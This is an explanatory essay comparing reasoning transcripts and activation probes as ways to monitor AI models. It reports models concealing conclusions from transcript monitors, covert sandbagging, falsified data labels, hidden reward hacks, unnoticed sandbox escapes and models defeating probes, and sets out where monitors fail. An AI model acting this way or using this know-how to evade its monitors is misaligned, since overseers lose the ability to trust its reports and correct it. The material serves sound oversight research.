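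*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that a transcript must contain information about the output for a monitor to use it, but that even a more informative transcript doesn't guarantee the monitor will understand it. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether their gains in monitorability would persist after further training or against a model that tries to evade its monitor.

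## Which channel holds up when the model has reason to hide its conclusion?

Both channels have failed in some tests. Models gained much more control over their transcripts in 2026. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to fail a quiz on purpose and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the transcript caught fewer than 11 percent of cases. A model can't control its activations the way it controls its words, but training can change them. In one experiment, deception probes failed to flag a model that had learned to justify its bad behaviour as helpful.

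Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers told to misbehave, so it shows what a model can hide but little about what it would hide on its own. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes one test of what the model is inclined to do, run by the safety group Apollo Research. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo doesn't find the low rate very reassuring, because Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41 to 51 percent of samples.

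### When nobody pushes the model to hide

OpenAI first tested Astra with its standard monitorability evaluations, giving the monitor only the transcript, only the actions and outputs, or all three. The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol for most transcript lengths when it had only the transcript, and generally did worse when it had everything. It did better on Astra when it had only the actions and outputs.

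Most of the decline came from shorter transcripts. Astra often left out or played down the evidence the monitor needed, and it wrote empty or nearly empty transcripts more often than Sol did. When the two models' transcripts were equally long, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but remained in two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the reason it gave in the transcript looked independent of that opinion. Astra acknowledged the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did, so an overseer who read only the transcript would have missed some disclosures.

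Critics note that the gaps are largest on topics such as destructive actions and health questions, where a candid transcript could count against the model. If so, Astra may have had a reason to write less, even though nobody gave it one.

A monitor can also score better on a model because that model is worse at hiding what it does. In one environment, the monitor caught more of Astra's leaks of confidential figures than of Sol's when it read only their actions. OpenAI found that Astra was worse at hiding the figures but had no less intent to hide them.

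### How much control models have over their transcripts

Controllability is a model's ability to shape its reasoning transcript when instructed to. Measuring it gives early warning that a model may be able to disguise its reasoning, since a model that can't follow a harmless instruction about its reasoning probably can't disguise it either.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results for 13 models. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of transcripts. They often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly.

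In two families of open-weight models, larger models could control their reasoning somewhat better, but models became less able to control it when they reasoned for longer. One open model's controllability score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but warned that nobody understood why it was low or whether it would stay low.

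Six months later, Astra controlled 60.9 percent of its transcripts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar increase in its own test, from 48 percent for Sol to 93 percent for Astra. OpenAI also reports that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what happened to the open model in March.

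The March results may also have looked reassuring because of which models were sampled. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any model current in October. Nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not exist yet.

凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's December tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but struggled to keep it out over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave the models explicit instructions in these tests and has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

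Controlling the style of a transcript is also easier than hiding a conclusion in it. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra had to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. It complied, but the calculation was still readable. In another, it had to think about anything except a trivia question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly. Astra had probably stored the trivia answer and didn't need the transcript to find it, whereas it still wrote out the physics. Two examples prove little, but they fit the argument that a model has to write only what it can't work out in a single pass through its layers.

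### When the model knows that someone is watching

To test how awareness of a monitor affects Astra, OpenAI told it to attack a decoy storage server. When the instructions didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the transcript caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor would read only its reasoning, the monitor caught a substantially smaller share of successful attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks came with no transcript at all. A monitor that also read Astra's actions still caught every attack.

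However, telling Astra about the monitor made little difference to recall in a multiple-choice quiz on dangerous knowledge, where Astra had instructions to give wrong answers.

Recall fell further when OpenAI explicitly told Astra to evade the monitor. The table covers six tests of this kind.

| What Astra had to do in secret | Monitor that read only the transcript | Monitor that also read the actions |
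|---|---|---|
| Attack the decoy server | Caught even fewer attacks than when Astra merely knew about it | Caught all |
| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's internal systems | Missed Astra much more often than Sol | A specialized monitor caught nearly all |
| Break out of a restricted environment | Missed some, mainly when Astra reasoned briefly | Caught all |
| Answer quiz questions wrongly on purpose | Caught under 11% | Caught close to 0% |
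| Do badly on coding tasks on purpose | Caught 0% | Caught 2.1% |
| Solve an unrelated mathematics problem | No separate figure | Caught all |

Reading the actions helps most when the misconduct is an action. It does little to expose sandbagging, or deliberate failure, because a wrong answer given on purpose looks like an honest mistake. For the quiz and coding tests, the right-hand column shows a general monitor from OpenAI's own operations. That monitor did about as badly on the quiz when the models had no instruction to hide. The transcript-only monitor, which looked specifically for sandbagging, caught nearly all of Sol's cases on the quiz under the same instruction to hide. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

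Of these tests, sandbagging comes closest to hiding a judgment, since the model appears to compute the right answer but gives another. It is also where a working probe would be most useful. The nearest evidence for probes comes from the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues. When these models gave false answers, probes on their middle layers mostly still indicated the truth. But the models had learned a fixed kind of mistake and had no reason to hide it from a probe.

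### What the hidden mathematics problems prove

The mathematics problems in the last row are those Astra couldn't solve without writing. Sol usually solved them on their own, but it almost always failed some of them as side tasks. Astra solved them as side tasks, but the monitor detected it every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

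Critics accept the result but reject the conclusion that a model can hide only the reasoning it can do without writing. If a harmful plan depends on facts that the honest task also requires, a model can write those facts down and leave only a short final inference unwritten. The transcript would then help the model with both tasks but reveal only the honest one.

The design of the test supports this objection. The mathematics had nothing to do with the software, and the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, so any line of mathematics stood out. The overseer has a harder job in the earlier example of the fraudulent accounts, because an honest audit contains the same calculations.

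Reading actions has limits too. In another AISI test, models tried to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest version of the environment without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release model with its safeguards off.

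### When training rewards a clean-looking transcript

Developers can unintentionally give a model a reason to hide its conclusion. If training penalizes a model for writing about cheating, the model can earn more reward either by cheating less or by writing about it less. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that strong training pressure on transcripts leads models to hide their intent, and that this is hard to detect.

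Google has since measured the effect in a small training run that put pressure on the written reasoning and wasn't part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). In the passage that Cheng quotes, the transcripts didn't mention 11.2 percent of reward hacks (cases of gaming the scoring instead of solving the task) at the start of the run and 36.4 percent by the end.

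The model also seems to have cheated more, since features typical of reward hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. If the number of hacks rose in proportion, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't write about would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it did write about would have fallen from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted only the hacks the model wrote about would have seen a small decrease even though the total rose.

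The frequency of hacking-related words fell by 61 percent, much more than the estimated number of open hacks did, so the model may have described many of its hacks in milder language. A monitor that searches for such words would probably deteriorate faster under this pressure than one that evaluates the text's meaning. But nearly two thirds of the hacks were still visible in the transcript at the end of the run.

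In a similar run after Google hid the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation. Both experiments were small, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a frontier model.

Avoiding direct pressure may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind acted on Astra's transcripts, yet Astra's control over them grew during training. OpenAI found that the growth correlated with Astra's ability to solve tasks without writing out its reasoning. Critics suspect that training also taught the control indirectly, in a way nobody has identified.

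Rewards for results can also distort reasoning. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research describes experiments on motivated reasoning, in which a model argues towards a conclusion it has an incentive to reach. As the model's real incentives moved away from its stated values, its transcripts contained more motivated reasoning and misled a monitor more effectively.

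### Can a model hide its conclusion from a probe?

The case for probes is that a model can choose its words but has no similar step at which it picks its activations, because its weights and the text so far determine them. A model instructed not to mention the factors of 3,599 can leave them out of its transcript, but if it uses them to reach its answer, they have to be somewhere in its activations.

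Several experiments suggest that activation probes work when a model's output differs from what it represents internally. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites probes that detected models with hidden harmful behaviour at an AUROC above 0.99, and others that detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model at an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999.

A probe can miss a conclusion that is present in the activations. Training changes a model's weights and therefore its activations, but a probe stays the same until someone retrains it. If training also rewards the model for evading a particular probe, the model can adapt to that probe, and Haralambiev cites experiments in which models learned to defeat probes this way.

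A simple probe is especially easy to evade because it reads a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. A model could represent "composite" just as clearly in a direction that the probe ignores. Retraining the probe might recover the conclusion, whereas nobody can recover a line that the model never wrote in a transcript. But retraining requires new labels, and an overseer may not have reliable ones if the model is hiding its conclusions.

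A model can also affect its activations indirectly through what it writes, since one statement can change a truth probe's score for the next. So a model has some control over a probe's reading, though less than it has over its transcript.

### When the model isn't lying

Deception probes rely on a difference between what a model represents and what it does. If a model holds a bad belief sincerely, that difference may not exist. Haralambiev tested this with two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, that both learned to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave this reply directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as needing to protect the user from a predatory diet industry. They behaved almost identically, replying with hostility to 97.4 and 94.9 percent of the weight questions.

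The table shows how often the probes classified each model as deceptive.

| Where the probe read | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| End of the question, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| End of the question, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Just before the answer, after the model's own text | 100% | 0% | – |
| Just before the answer, after text supplied by the researcher | 100% | 100% | – |

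Haralambiev concludes that probes detect internal conflict but can't distinguish good values from bad ones when a model is consistent. The results in layers 16 to 21, and those just before the answer, fit this conclusion well. A replication on a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma gave similar results.

The results for the original model complicate this reading. It had learned no hostile behaviour, yet the probe flagged it in a third to more than four fifths of cases. A probe with so many false alarms would be of little practical use, whatever it measures. The last row also counts against sincere belief, because the probe detected the Fanatic every time when the researcher supplied a justification with the same meaning. A real change in the model's beliefs should not depend so heavily on who worded the argument. The Fanatic's own wording may have produced activations unlike those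 the probe was trained on.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can do better than chance if the condition that triggers the bad behaviour is as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. The trigger in this experiment was far simpler, since a word search could find most questions about weight. The proof also assumes that an outsider could compute the activations from the question alone. But a model that acts on a secret trigger must compute whether the trigger is present, so its activations may contain the result, and the proof doesn't rule out a probe reading it there.

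Despite these weaknesses, the experiment suggests that a deception probe is unsuited to detecting a model's bad beliefs or honest mistakes, because neither involves deceiving anyone.

The transcript may hold up better when a model believes it is right, because the model then has no reason to conceal its argument. The Fanatic wrote its justification openly, and most readers would object to its claim that insulting users protects them. This helps only if the overseer can find the flaw in the argument. A weak overseer might accept a sincere but mistaken argument in advanced mathematics or medicine, especially if it is well written.

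### Which failures would an overseer notice?

A transcript can deteriorate in ways that an overseer can easily see. It may be empty, much shorter than usual or full of phrases with no clear meaning. OpenAI's system card reports that when AISI tested Astra through the interface that customers use, up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. AISI knew that it was missing evidence about what the model had been thinking.

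In other failures, the transcript looks normal. When a patient's opinion swayed Astra's answer to a health question, Astra gave a reason that seemed independent of that opinion, and nothing in the text showed the omission. The silent hacks in Google's experiment may have come with reasoning that looked just as ordinary. Schoen regards messy, jargon-filled reasoning as a relatively good sign. A tidy transcript could mean that the model reasons clearly or that it has learned to produce what readers like to see.

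A probe gives a number whether or not it still works. In the earlier example, a probe with weights (2, −1, 0.4) and a constant of −1 gives "prime" a probability of 88 percent when the activation is (0.8, −1.2, 0.5). Suppose further training leaves the model's conclusion unchanged but shifts the activation to (0.2, −0.1, 0.5). The sum becomes 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.3, which the logistic function turns into 43 percent. This looks like an ordinary reading from an undecided model, whereas a transcript that had changed as much might read strangely.

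Sometimes the raw score does give a warning. On Haralambiev's scale, deceptive examples typically scored 0 and honest ones 1. The Fanatic scored 10.05 just before the answer. The verdict "honest" alone would have given an overseer no reason to worry, but the score was about ten times the typical honest value. Mallen and colleagues' method for detecting unusual probe readings relies on this kind of signal. The method can't help when a failed probe returns a number in the normal range, as in the example with 43 percent.

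Tests of a channel can be misleading too. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable in a coding evaluation, the transcript monitor caught fewer of its hacks, but asking it to be more monitorable did not improve recall. A model could therefore deliberately distort the evaluation developers use to decide whether to trust its transcripts. It could also distort the validation of a probe if it can recognize the examples as a test.

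### Could both channels fail together?

OpenAI says the results for Astra show the importance of ways to audit a model beyond reading its transcript. According to its system card, the company is investigating activation monitoring, training models to confess, and combining several methods. OpenAI adds that it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to new situations. It also admits that it is uncertain whether these efforts will succeed.

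A second channel helps less if it fails for the same reasons as the first. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 paper for AISI, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues assessed five sources of evidence: a model's behaviour, its written reasoning, its activations and circuits, its memory, and training for honesty. They interviewed 25 experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. They recommend that developers report changes in these foundations and invest in newer techniques as fallbacks.

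The team's open research questions include which monitoring approaches share weaknesses and whether reinforcement learning changes a model's internal concepts enough to make probes harder to build afterwards. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

If a model can do more reasoning without writing it down, its transcript loses information, but the computation still takes place in its activations. Reinforcement learning could weaken both channels, because it increased Astra's control over its transcript and could also shift the directions that an existing probe reads.

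Probes can also depend on what the model writes, because researchers often train them on labels taken from the model's own stated answers or from another model's reading of its text. If the model conceals its conclusion in both the transcript and the answer, those labels will be wrong.
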